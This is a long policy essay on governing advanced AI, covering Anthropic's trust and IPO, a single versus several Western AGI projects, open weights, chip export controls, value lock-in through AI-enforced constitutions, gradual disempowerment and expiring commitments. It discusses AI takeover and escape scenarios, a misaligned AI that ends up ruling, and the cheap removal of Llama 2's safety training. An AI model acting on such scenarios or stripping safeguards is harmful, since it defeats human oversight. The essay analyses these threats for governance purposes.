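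The trust's powers may not be permanent, because anyone with enough votes can amend them. Before the October filing, Anthropic could convert the trust's share into an ordinary one only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. But the trust agreement was not public, and loops presumed that it let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. AI Lab Watch had raised a similar concern earlier. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

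That matters because OpenAI's board lost to its own staff and main business partner, while Anthropic's new structure mainly protects it from outside shareholders. Anthropic's employees also hold valuable equity. If they and the founders opposed a costly decision by the trust's directors, they might win by a formal vote instead of by threatening to resign.

Business partners can pressure a company without having any votes in it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 800 times the donations that OpenAI's founders announced in 2015. Delaying a model for safety could therefore cost Anthropic sales and funding while it owes a great deal.

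Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target. No such test of the trust is publicly known so far. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust's members look more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. If so, the trust could work as designed and still approve most of what management wanted.

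### One project or several

Governments could also decide how many organisations build advanced AI. In the Forethought paper *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) consider merging Western efforts into one project, probably with heavy US government involvement. They find arguments on both sides about how a merger would affect racing and security, but tentatively oppose it because it would concentrate power.

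A single project would end the race between Western companies, which could otherwise cut corners on safety to beat one another. Its effect on the race with China is less clear. By pooling its chips, the West might gain a larger lead and could then slow down without falling behind, but China might respond by speeding up. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the project, and one critic of the paper thought this was the most important effect.

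A single project would also have mixed effects on security, because it would give spies fewer places to attack but be a more valuable target. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a single secret effort under military control, and Klaus Fuchs still passed its designs to the Soviet Union. A government could also impose strict security on several companies without merging them.

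The argument about power more clearly favors having several companies over a single project. Competing companies have reason to sell access to their best models, so customers and other governments get capable AI too. A single project could keep its best system for itself, and a small group that controlled it might be able to seize lasting power. One critic suspected that competing companies would also hold back their strongest systems. The reply was that any one of them could then make a lot of money by selling access to its own.

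Critics who favour merging projects say that each additional project adds another chance that someone builds a misaligned AI. If each of five projects has an independent 5% chance of disaster, the total risk is about 23%. But the risks probably aren't independent, because the projects use similar methods and hire from the same group of researchers. If they all share the same flaw or all avoid it, the total stays at 5%.

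The choice therefore depends on how much a merger reduces one risk and increases the other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a merger cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 15%, but raises the risk that, if there is no AI takeover, a small group seizes power, from 5% to 12%. The chance of avoiding both is then 76% with several projects and about 75% with one. Changing any of these estimates by a couple of percentage points could reverse the result, and nobody can estimate the risks that precisely.

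Hadshar and Davidson recommend improving the outcome whether AI projects merge or stay separate, instead of trying to make a merger more likely. This is sensible for anyone acting early, since stronger security and checks on insiders misusing AI would help either way. Waiting to merge also seems safer, because governments could probably merge several projects later more easily than they could break up one that had become very powerful.

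A project shared by several countries might spread power more widely. In *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought tentatively supports one and includes a draft treaty, though it expects many of the specifics to be wrong. In a podcast, Forethought discusses Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and ten other countries formed in 1964. Members' votes depended on their investment, and the United States started with 61%. Its share fell as other countries joined, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Intelsat was useful for decades partly because members could adjust its terms. But the leading country had less to lose by sharing communications satellites than it would by sharing AGI, because satellites gave nobody a chance to dominate the world.

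### Open and closed models

A company gives up control of a model if it publishes the weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can then copy the weights and change how the model behaves. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

Publishing a model is irreversible, but the model matters less for competition as better ones replace it. By 2026, few businesses had reason to use Llama 2. A model's dangers may not fade, however. If it could help someone make a dangerous virus, it would remain just as dangerous after much stronger models existed, unless vaccines and other defences improved.

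There are good reasons to publish models anyway. Researchers can study an open model's workings, businesses can run it without sending private data to another company, and governments can avoid depending on a foreign supplier. Open models also make it harder for a few companies to control access to AI.

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, so that they are developed first. His examples include better air filtration against disease, secure software and tools that help people judge information. He is also concerned about who gains power, so he wants these defences to work without giving a central authority much more of it, and he sees open development as one way to achieve that.

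The strategy works best when defenders can use a new tool before attackers do. Suppose an open model finds a weakness in a widely used program. Publishing the model helps defenders if the program's maintainers fix the weakness within a day and attackers need a week to exploit it. But a hospital that takes six months to install the fix is vulnerable for most of that time. Buterin acknowledges that superintelligence could overwhelm such defences. In 2025 he suggested that governments might need the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, which would require much more central coordination than the rest of his strategy.

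Low prices and open weights have made Chinese models popular with software developers. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that they have often been among the most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies.

If a government later wanted businesses to stop using these models, some could stop more easily than others. A company that sends simple requests to a model can often switch suppliers quickly. One that has trained the model on its own data and built software around it would have to repeat much of that work and test the replacement. A ban would be easier to sustain if companies could switch to a good open model from another country.

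### Chip export controls

Export controls are the largest government attempt to influence which countries build advanced AI. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed slower chips that complied, and the government tightened the rules a year later.

The limits on chips have since loosened in some ways. Since January 2026, the government has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China under conditions that include independent testing in the United States, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The H200 is more powerful than the H100, whose sale to China the 2022 rules blocked. Limits on chipmaking equipment have been firmer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it has never delivered one of them to China.

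China still has far less computing power than the United States. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI used satellite images to study one of China's largest data centres, a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports Epoch's estimate that the site has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. The main constraint is chips rather than electricity. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing as Chinese chips with the same power, so a Chinese site with the same electricity supply as an American one would have 40% of its capacity.

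Estimates of China's total computing power vary widely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put it at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100 chips, but warned that this could be far off because outsiders can't count smuggled chips or the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the total at 4.6 million and expects it to reach 8.8 million in 2027. The institute expects the portion rented abroad to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million, or from about 22% of the total to 32%. Export controls restrict sales of chips much more than remote use of them.

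China's models are also closer to the best American ones than its computing power would suggest. The institute estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI, but a lead of only about 6.5 months. According to Heffernan, the institute would expect a lead of about 13 months if Chinese companies did not train their models on the outputs of American ones. On these estimates, training on those outputs, which chip controls can't stop, cuts the lead in half.

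Critics of the controls argue that they push China to become self-sufficient. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* reports that Beijing has told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Huawei has moved up the release of a new training chip by nine months. The memory-chip maker YMTC grew despite American restrictions, according to The Wire China's *Scoring the AI Race, a Year after the DeepSeek Shock* (2026).

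China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before 2022, so the controls can't explain all of this. They probably made Chinese chips more attractive to Chinese customers, but supply remains a problem. At SMIC, China's main chip foundry, only an estimated 26% of chips made with its most advanced mass-production process work, compared with 90% at its Taiwanese rival TSMC, so SMIC has to make about three and a half times as many chips to get the same number of working ones. Epoch expects Huawei's total output in 2026 to provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

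On this evidence, the controls have slowed China while encouraging it to build an industry that would make future controls less effective. The delay's usefulness depends on what the United States does with it. Some supporters want a larger lead so that American companies can slow down and work on safety. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, the United States treats each gain as a reason to seek a larger lead and never uses the time for safety work.

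The controls could also make a later agreement harder to reach and enforce. The Institute for Progress expects about 65% of China's AI computing power in 2027 to come from American-designed chips. If the controls lead China to replace these with its own, the United States will have less to offer in exchange for limits on AI, and a treaty that relies on tracking chips will be harder to enforce.

### Why some terms lasted longer than others

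OpenAI kept the nonprofit control in its 2019 structure but dropped the cap on returns. The difference probably comes from who could defend each term and how much keeping it would hold OpenAI back. The attorneys general had the legal power to protect the nonprofit and held no shares. They let the cap go in exchange for other concessions, and OpenAI needed investors who insisted on ordinary equity. The promise of openness had no comparable defender, and keeping it became a greater competitive disadvantage as OpenAI's research became more valuable to rivals.

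Anthropic's trust costs investors little as long as it agrees with management. The trust would be more likely to survive a disagreement that cost investors a lot if someone outside the company could enforce the trust's decisions, as the attorneys general did for OpenAI's nonprofit. Publishing the trust agreement would also help, because outsiders can't object to its terms being weakened if they have never seen them.

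Other early choices last because they are physically hard to undo. Once a model's weights are published, they remain available even if nobody defends the decision, because copies already exist. Export limits on chipmaking machines have held better than those on chips, partly because only one company makes the most advanced machines and they are too large to smuggle in luggage. Even these limits will matter less if China learns to make its own machines.

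OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit in 2015, and law that existed long before modern AI played a large part in preserving that choice. It survived ten years later because state officials had the authority and staff to spend more than a year reviewing a complicated deal. People who want AI companies' early commitments to last therefore have a reason to invest in regulators too, even before they know which commitments will need defending.

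## Whether advanced AI could make later correction impossible

State attorneys general could still protect OpenAI's nonprofit in 2025 because courts could make the company obey the law. People who leave a problem for later governance assume that officials will still have such powers when they need them. Advanced AI could make that assumption false, either suddenly, if whoever controls the AI can make their rules permanent, or slowly, if governments stop depending on their citizens.

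### What counts as lock-in

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the most careful definition of lock-in, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a particular time if two things are true:

- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out.
- After that time, there is much less uncertainty, and far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability.

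For example, ten forms of world government might each have a 10% chance of prevailing in the long run. If a war leaves two of them with a 48% chance each and the other eight with a combined 4%, the war has locked in a great deal, even though nobody knows which of the two will prevail.

This definition doesn't depend on whether anyone can leave the new situation. Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, by contrast, described lock-in as key aspects of the future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues object that one then has to specify who can't change them. If a dictator could repeal a law tomorrow but certainly never will, the law is settled even though the dictator hasn't lost the ability to change it.

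*What is lock-in?* quotes another definition, under which a property is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. This definition could exclude a society that goes through booms and busts forever, because its condition keeps changing even though its range of possible futures is narrow.

Finnveden and colleagues admit that the definition based on uncertainty has its own weakness. It treats a ruler's rash decision the same as the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries and would still listen to a good argument. It is also awkward for lawmakers, because under this definition the right to amend a law keeps the future open only if there is a real chance that someone will use it.

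### An AI that enforces a constitution

Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely. The power might be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government. It would take four steps:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI could run the country, or the government could build all military and police robots to obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that don't.
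3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. As the working AGIs learn and change, restart the original version to check that they still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the fourth step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court to interpret their words. Unlike a written constitution, a stored AI could answer questions about situations that the drafters never imagined.

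Copying is the most secure part of the plan. If three copies of a record each have an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that at least two are corrupt is 0.03%. With five copies, the chance that a majority are corrupt is about 0.001%. However, copying would not fix a mistake in the original, since every copy would contain it.

Enforcement might also become cheap. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, having one AI watch one person constantly would cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the same surveillance would cost roughly $300 to $15,000 a year ten years later.

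The AI's goals are less secure. Nobody yet knows how to align an AGI reliably. A dominant power would face an easier problem than today's companies do, because it would need only human-level AI, could spend heavily on inspecting it, and would have no competitors to keep up with. If alignment still failed, misaligned AI would probably rule, and that would be no easier to correct.

Even a well-aligned AI has to keep learning about the world, and learning might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems often, and asking many copies to judge a hard case after hearing the facts in different orders. If some argument kept leading copies away from their original goals, an institution could stop its systems from considering that argument. In the extreme case, it would halt progress in philosophy, and its constitution would survive because nobody could work out what was wrong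 with it.

Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable in this way for a trillion years, if it doesn't meet aliens. They don't estimate how likely anyone is to build such a society.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) doubts that immortality produces stable values. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change. Software can be copied forever, but people keep altering it, and it stops working as everything around it changes. Hanson also doubts that one power could take over the world, except if a single AI improves extremely fast, which he thinks unlikely.

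His examples are strongest against an institution that has to compete, because rivals force it to adapt. An institution that had already defeated every rival could accept stagnation in exchange for stability. The main disagreement is therefore whether anyone could become that dominant. MacAskill thinks such dominance is reasonably likely in the decades after AGI. He adds that one country could start with its own territory, and that two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty if each could verify the other's AI.

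### Immortal rulers and designed citizens

MacAskill describes three other technologies that would give people more control over the distant future. The first is immortality. Digital minds don't age, and medicine might eventually stop people from ageing too. He imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

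Rulers could also design the minds that succeed them. Most future minds will probably be AI systems, and their designers will be able to choose the systems' preferences. A dictator could create a population that sincerely supported the regime, and would then need no secret police. Even in a free society, parents who can choose their children's values might end moral progress, if it depends partly on young people rejecting some of their parents' beliefs.

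Third, people might modify themselves so that their opinions can't change. A religious zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt, and social pressure might lead more ordinary people to do the same. This would matter most if those people also lived for a very long time and kept their power.

Other developments would prevent the events that usually upset a ruler's plans. At technological maturity, when people have discovered essentially every technology, no new invention could disturb the existing order. A global concentration of power would eliminate foreign rivals, and a dictator would no longer have to listen to opponents' moral arguments.

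Many powers could also coexist permanently if defending territory became much easier than conquering it, because the first division of territory might then last. MacAskill thinks this could apply to space, where the energy the Sun produces in minutes or hours might be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy. Whether governments gave star systems to the first to arrive or auctioned them, the first owners could keep them indefinitely.

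MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which leaders secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure it for another 20, then for another 40, and so on. He thinks people may already be able to start this process, before the technology for permanent control exists.

But longer terms are not enough by themselves. To reach escape velocity, rulers must become safer faster than new dangers appear. If they have a 10% chance of losing power in every period, they have only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and they will eventually fall. If the risk halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of staying in power forever.

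### Whether later events will wash out early choices

The wash-out objection starts from the observation that empires, religions and moral codes have changed constantly, and that almost nobody has had an intended effect on events a thousand years later. The theologian Peter Abelard may have influenced modern values, but nobody in the 12th century could have predicted how. Improving the next million years, as some people now hope to do, would be far harder.

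The long-run effects of an early choice could vanish even if history became more orderly. Competition might favour whichever values help a society to grow, so that very different societies end up with the same values. Careful moral reflection might also bring everyone to similar conclusions. In either case, an early choice would affect how societies develop along the way but not the eventual outcome. If the future stays chaotic, the choice would still have effects, but nobody could tell in advance whether they would be good.

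MacAskill replies that past flux need not continue. A roulette ball moves unpredictably and still comes to rest in one slot. Finnveden and colleagues give the reply more substance by listing the main reasons why governments have fallen or changed:

| Cause of change | Past example | What might end it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | One power dominates the world |
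| Ageing and death | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese communism | Leaders stop ageing, or AI replaces them |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | People run out of major inventions |
| Rebellion | Soldiers joined a coup or refused to stop one | Loyal AI replaces soldiers and police |

Most dictators seem to lose power for reasons other than ageing. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Immortality would therefore do little to keep dictators in power unless something also protected them from rebels and foreign armies.

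To last, a regime would have to remove nearly all of the causes of collapse. If each of the four carried a 5% risk of collapse per decade, a regime that removed three would still have less than a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years. An AI-enforced constitution is the most serious threat because it might address several causes at once, but only if the dominant power has already overcome its foreign rivals.

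There is also some evidence against constant flux. The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) cites research tracing differences in people's values today to institutions that disappeared long ago. This shows that the effects of institutions can last after they are gone, though studies of human history can't show that anything will last for millions of years.

Finnveden and colleagues also argue that if society has some fixed chance of entering a permanently stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance of this happening within 1,000 years is 63%. This supports the view that society will eventually stabilize, but not that it will do so soon. If lock-in were many centuries away, there would be plenty of time to govern AI later.

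Many people who accept the wash-out objection make an exception for human extinction, because an extinct species can't recover. MacAskill argues that this exception is weaker than it looks, because others might replace humanity. He estimates a more than 50% chance that another intelligent species would evolve on Earth, and around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of space. At 50% each, there is only a 25% chance that nobody would replace humanity. Preventing extinction therefore mainly affects who will live here, and its value depends on how humans compare with their replacements. If the replacements would do equally well, preventing extinction would be only about a quarter as valuable as it first seems.

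Preventing an AI takeover depends on a similar judgement, since the AI would probably build a civilisation of its own. MacAskill argues that people who feel able to compare human and AI civilisations have no strong reason to refuse to compare two human ones. This is a good reply to people who work only on extinction and takeover, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks all such comparisons are guesses.

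### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. He thinks most of the fall will come from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

For example, suppose the future were scored from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points. If an election with two equally likely winners moved the expected score up or down by 10 points, it would remove a third of the variance. The standard deviation would fall by 18%, to 14.1 points. The election would be extremely important, but most of the uncertainty would remain for later generations to settle.

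MacAskill gives reasons for the estimate but no calculation. When he wrote in 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He expects AGI to make one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest. Rapid change would then give its leaders a reason to secure their position, and longer lives would give them more to gain from keeping it. Rulers have often tried to entrench themselves and crush rival ideologies, so he expects some to use the new technology to do the same.

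The figure depends heavily on how likely these events are. A fall of a third could come from a 50% chance of events that settle two thirds of the variance. Someone who put the chance at 10% would expect a fall of only 7%.

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his own case that this century could be the most important in history, and called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues later made a detailed case that lock-in is possible, but no comparable work exists on how probable it is.

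### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose the power to correct mistakes even if no one seizes control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that modern states and markets serve people largely because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, governments and companies have less to lose by ignoring the public.

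Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work, and a general strike stops half of that work. The government loses 40% of its revenue and has to negotiate. If AI later reduces the share from work to 10%, the same strike costs the government only 5% and puts much less pressure on it, even though citizens have kept every legal right.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence compared with AI but may become richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer reliably meet their basic needs. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment, because people with little influence would find it hard to protect their income.

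Culture might change for a similar reason. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that societies have so far needed cultures that kept people productive, and therefore alive. Once AI does the work, a culture that harms people could spread without making its society poorer.

The closest existing examples are states that depend on oil income. The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman to argue that governments neglect citizens whose labour they don't need. It claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for extensive public services. Those two countries are better evidence that a government can keep its people fairly comfortable while giving them little say.

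Norway had been a democracy for decades before it found large oil fields in 1969, and its voters kept control of the money. This suggests that strong institutions can survive new wealth if they exist before it arrives. But AI could test them more severely because it might replace workers, soldiers and civil servants, which oil never did in Norway.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this theory for including only the feedback that makes things worse. People who fear losing their jobs or influence form movements, vote for new parties and sometimes riot. He expects conflict to start before the most advanced AI arrives, because people anticipate it, and thinks this conflict could slow, redirect or reverse the process. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly notes that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

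This is a strong objection to any claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable. But votes matter only if officials carry out the result, and protest is most effective while the economy still needs the protesters. Opposition that began after AI had replaced most workers might be too weak. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly treats disempowerment as permanent only once people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it.

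The proposed remedies therefore tend to involve acting early. The paper on token taxes proposes that governments tax the use of AI before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. Carvalho, an Oxford economist, favours competition policy and changes to political institutions. A tax could fund an income for people, but it wouldn't restore their bargaining power unless they also controlled the government that collected it.

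### Commitments that expire

If AI can make rules permanent, choosing good rules early becomes more important and choosing bad ones more dangerous. Hanson makes this point in criticising MacAskill's 2022 book, which favoured international limits on dominant countries so that humanity would have time to reflect on its values. A body strong enough to impose those limits might itself lock in its own values. MacAskill had acknowledged part of the problem, writing that people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in later, which he called the lock-in paradox.

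AI could also make commitments dangerously hard to reverse. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns that two sides might use AI to commit themselves to incompatible demands. Neither could then back down, even to avoid a war that both wanted to prevent.

One answer is to make early commitments explicitly temporary. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes that major new laws and institutions should end after a fixed period, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorise them. The period could instead depend on how much computing has taken place. If AI did a century's worth of research in five years, a 20-year term might keep a rule in force long after people knew it was mistaken.

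The idea of setting rules for a limited time is an old one. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat's founders began with interim agreements in 1964. They started negotiating permanent terms in 1969, and these came into force in 1973. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in Intelsat.

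The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) suggests that this provision may have made the treaty possible.

Expiry dates also have drawbacks. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of winning 10,000 units of resources and will otherwise get 1. Suppose also that each cares about proportional gains, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Each would then value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, and both would gladly accept 5,000. If their agreement expires after 20 years and one country by then has a 95% chance of winning, that country will refuse anything below about 6,300. Both sides can foresee this, so they may spend the 20 years racing to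 be the stronger one at renewal.

A permanent agreement avoids that race but may bind people to a choice they made before they understood it. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the country's wealth. Many people struggling with very high inflation sold theirs for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can commit in advance, perhaps to 10% of their eventual share, and letting an impartial judge cancel agreements that were clearly unwise from the start.

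Temporary rules seem best suited to questions people expect to learn a lot about. Forethought's examples include what rights AI systems should have, who may use resources in space and how to govern a project to build AGI. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends expiry dates for AI systems that governments introduce in an emergency, along with independent boards that can withdraw permission sooner.

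Rules that expire unless renewed are less suitable for protecting elections or preventing coups, because a government that wanted to abolish such protections could let them lapse. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could instead resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Designers would still have to decide who may vote, and that decision could become very hard to change.

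Renewal also has to be a real choice. A government that controls loyal AI police for 20 years may leave people too afraid to vote against it at the end. An expiry date protects people only if they can still enforce it, so a temporary grant of power needs limits on what its holders can do in the meantime.

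## Waiting for knowledge while keeping options open

An expiry date makes an early rule easier to undo. A government can instead delay the rule until it knows more, and use the time to make sure it can still act later. The better choice depends on which mistakes would be hardest to reverse.

### Option value

Economists developed the theory of this choice in the 1970s while studying what to do with wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people could build on now or later, without yet knowing how much they would value it as wilderness. People who wait can still build if they learn that the wilderness has little value, but those who build can't get it back if they learn that it was precious. Someone who ignores the chance to learn will therefore tend to build too soon. The French economist Claude Henry published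 a similar result the same year. Economists call the extra benefit of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

This argument can favour either side of the debate about AI. A company can't recall a model after publishing its weights, which is a reason to restrict AI early. But legislatures are slow to repeal laws, so a restriction can outlast its purpose, and the years of lost products and research can't be recovered. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing*, a paper on pollution, explains that lasting damage favours earlier policy, while the sunk costs of policy favour later policy. The economist Sims notes that the costs of policy often have the larger effect in such models, and has studied whether this changes when damage has a tipping point.

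In this invented example, payoffs are relative to never acting. A binding rule always subtracts 10 from the payoff. It also adds 30 if a certain risk is real, which has a probability of one half. A government that waits will find out whether the risk is real, but by then it may no longer be able to impose the rule.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Bind now | ½ × 30 − 10 | 5 |
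| Wait, with a 40% chance that action is still possible | 0.4 × ½ × (30 − 10) | 4 |
| Spend 1 on capacity, then wait with a 90% chance | 0.9 × ½ × (30 − 10) − 1 | 8 |

Waiting without spending on capacity is slightly worse than adopting a binding rule now, but spending on capacity and then waiting is much better than either. Without that spending, waiting would beat the immediate rule only if the chance of acting later were above 50%, and that chance may shrink as AI advances.

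The example also assumes that waiting reveals the truth. If the evidence exposes a real risk only 70% of the time, preparing and waiting is worth 5.3, barely more than binding now. The loss from a mistaken rule matters just as much. If the government could repeal an unnecessary rule soon enough to avoid 8 of the 10 units of loss, binding now would be worth 9, making it the best choice.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. People learn much of what they know about AI's risks by building and using it, so a government that halts development may also stop some of the learning it was waiting for.

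### Slower adoption when harm may be irreversible

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, used similar reasoning to ask how quickly an economy should adopt AI. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. For example, schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the damage grows in proportion to the technology's power.

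When the potential damage is large, a sector should switch once:

this year's gain from switching > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × long-run loss from being stuck

Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous and assume that, if it is, a disaster takes 20 years on average to occur. The chance that a disaster is still coming falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later.

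In their numerical example, half the sectors can't switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, and their rule implies that even the safest sectors should wait about 18 years. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

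A better technology can take longer to spread because the damage from being stuck with it also grows faster. The example discounts the future by 4% a year, so permanent damage that grows by 3.8% a year adds up to 500 times the first year's damage, compared with about 71 times at 2.6% growth. The benefits of a fast-growing technology also come mostly in the distant future, so a short delay loses a small share of them.

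This result is fragile. With a discount rate of 5% and everything else the same, the model's rule leads to full adoption of the faster technology after about 32 years and of the slower one after about 36, which reverses the order. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that faster growth should speed up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. The advice to adopt gradually is more robust than the advice to adopt a better technology more slowly.

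The model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how many sectors use AI, so they lose no information by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that trying AI in a few sectors might teach people how to use it safely. They add that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse, and that nobody knows the right values for most of the inputs. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, and it covers the use of AI but not its development. A system that escaped its developer's control could cause a disaster before any ordinary business had adopted it.

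Companies in the model adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. A different tax for each sector would correct this, but a government would need to know a lot about each sector to set the right rate. A simpler policy lets sectors with little potential for harm decide when to adopt AI and bars the most dangerous ones from adopting it until a set date. This result supports early limits on certain uses of AI, such as running power grids, much more than it supports a general delay.

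In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people can learn both by waiting and by scaling up the technology. Scaling up is risky because nobody can undo it. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), explains why with an example: people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend that the regulator cap how far a developer can scale up in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the developer knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others. A developer that stays below the cap has probably learned something worrying or wants to be able to stop later, and society benefits in both cases. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the policy halfway. But the model has only one developer, and the regulator can always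 enforce the cap. A national cap would achieve less if companies abroad kept scaling up.

### Building the capacity to regulate

The example's third choice, to build capacity and wait, closely resembles a strategy from the Institute for Law & AI, a research group. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while spending almost without limit on their ability to regulate later. Their case has four assumptions:

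1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, will arrive within ten years.
2. People are deeply uncertain about what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, and how society should handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
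4. Governments need years to build the institutions for this, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would be worth its cost if it had a 5% chance of improving such an important transition. This argument is reasonable when the cost is money, but politicians have limited time and attention. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it could not pursue every promising measure.

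Most of their proposals would help officials to learn more or to act faster:

- **Information:** Companies would publish their safety plans and privately report more sensitive details to a federal agency. Independent auditors would later check both the plans and whether companies follow them. An abandoned federal rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.
- **Whistleblowers:** The law would protect AI company employees who report a serious danger to the government, even if their employer has broken no law. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects only staff whose work involves catastrophic risks.
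- **Testing and staff:** Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, a permanent legal basis and more money. Its British counterpart gets about ten times as much funding. A reserve of private experts could advise the government in an emergency.
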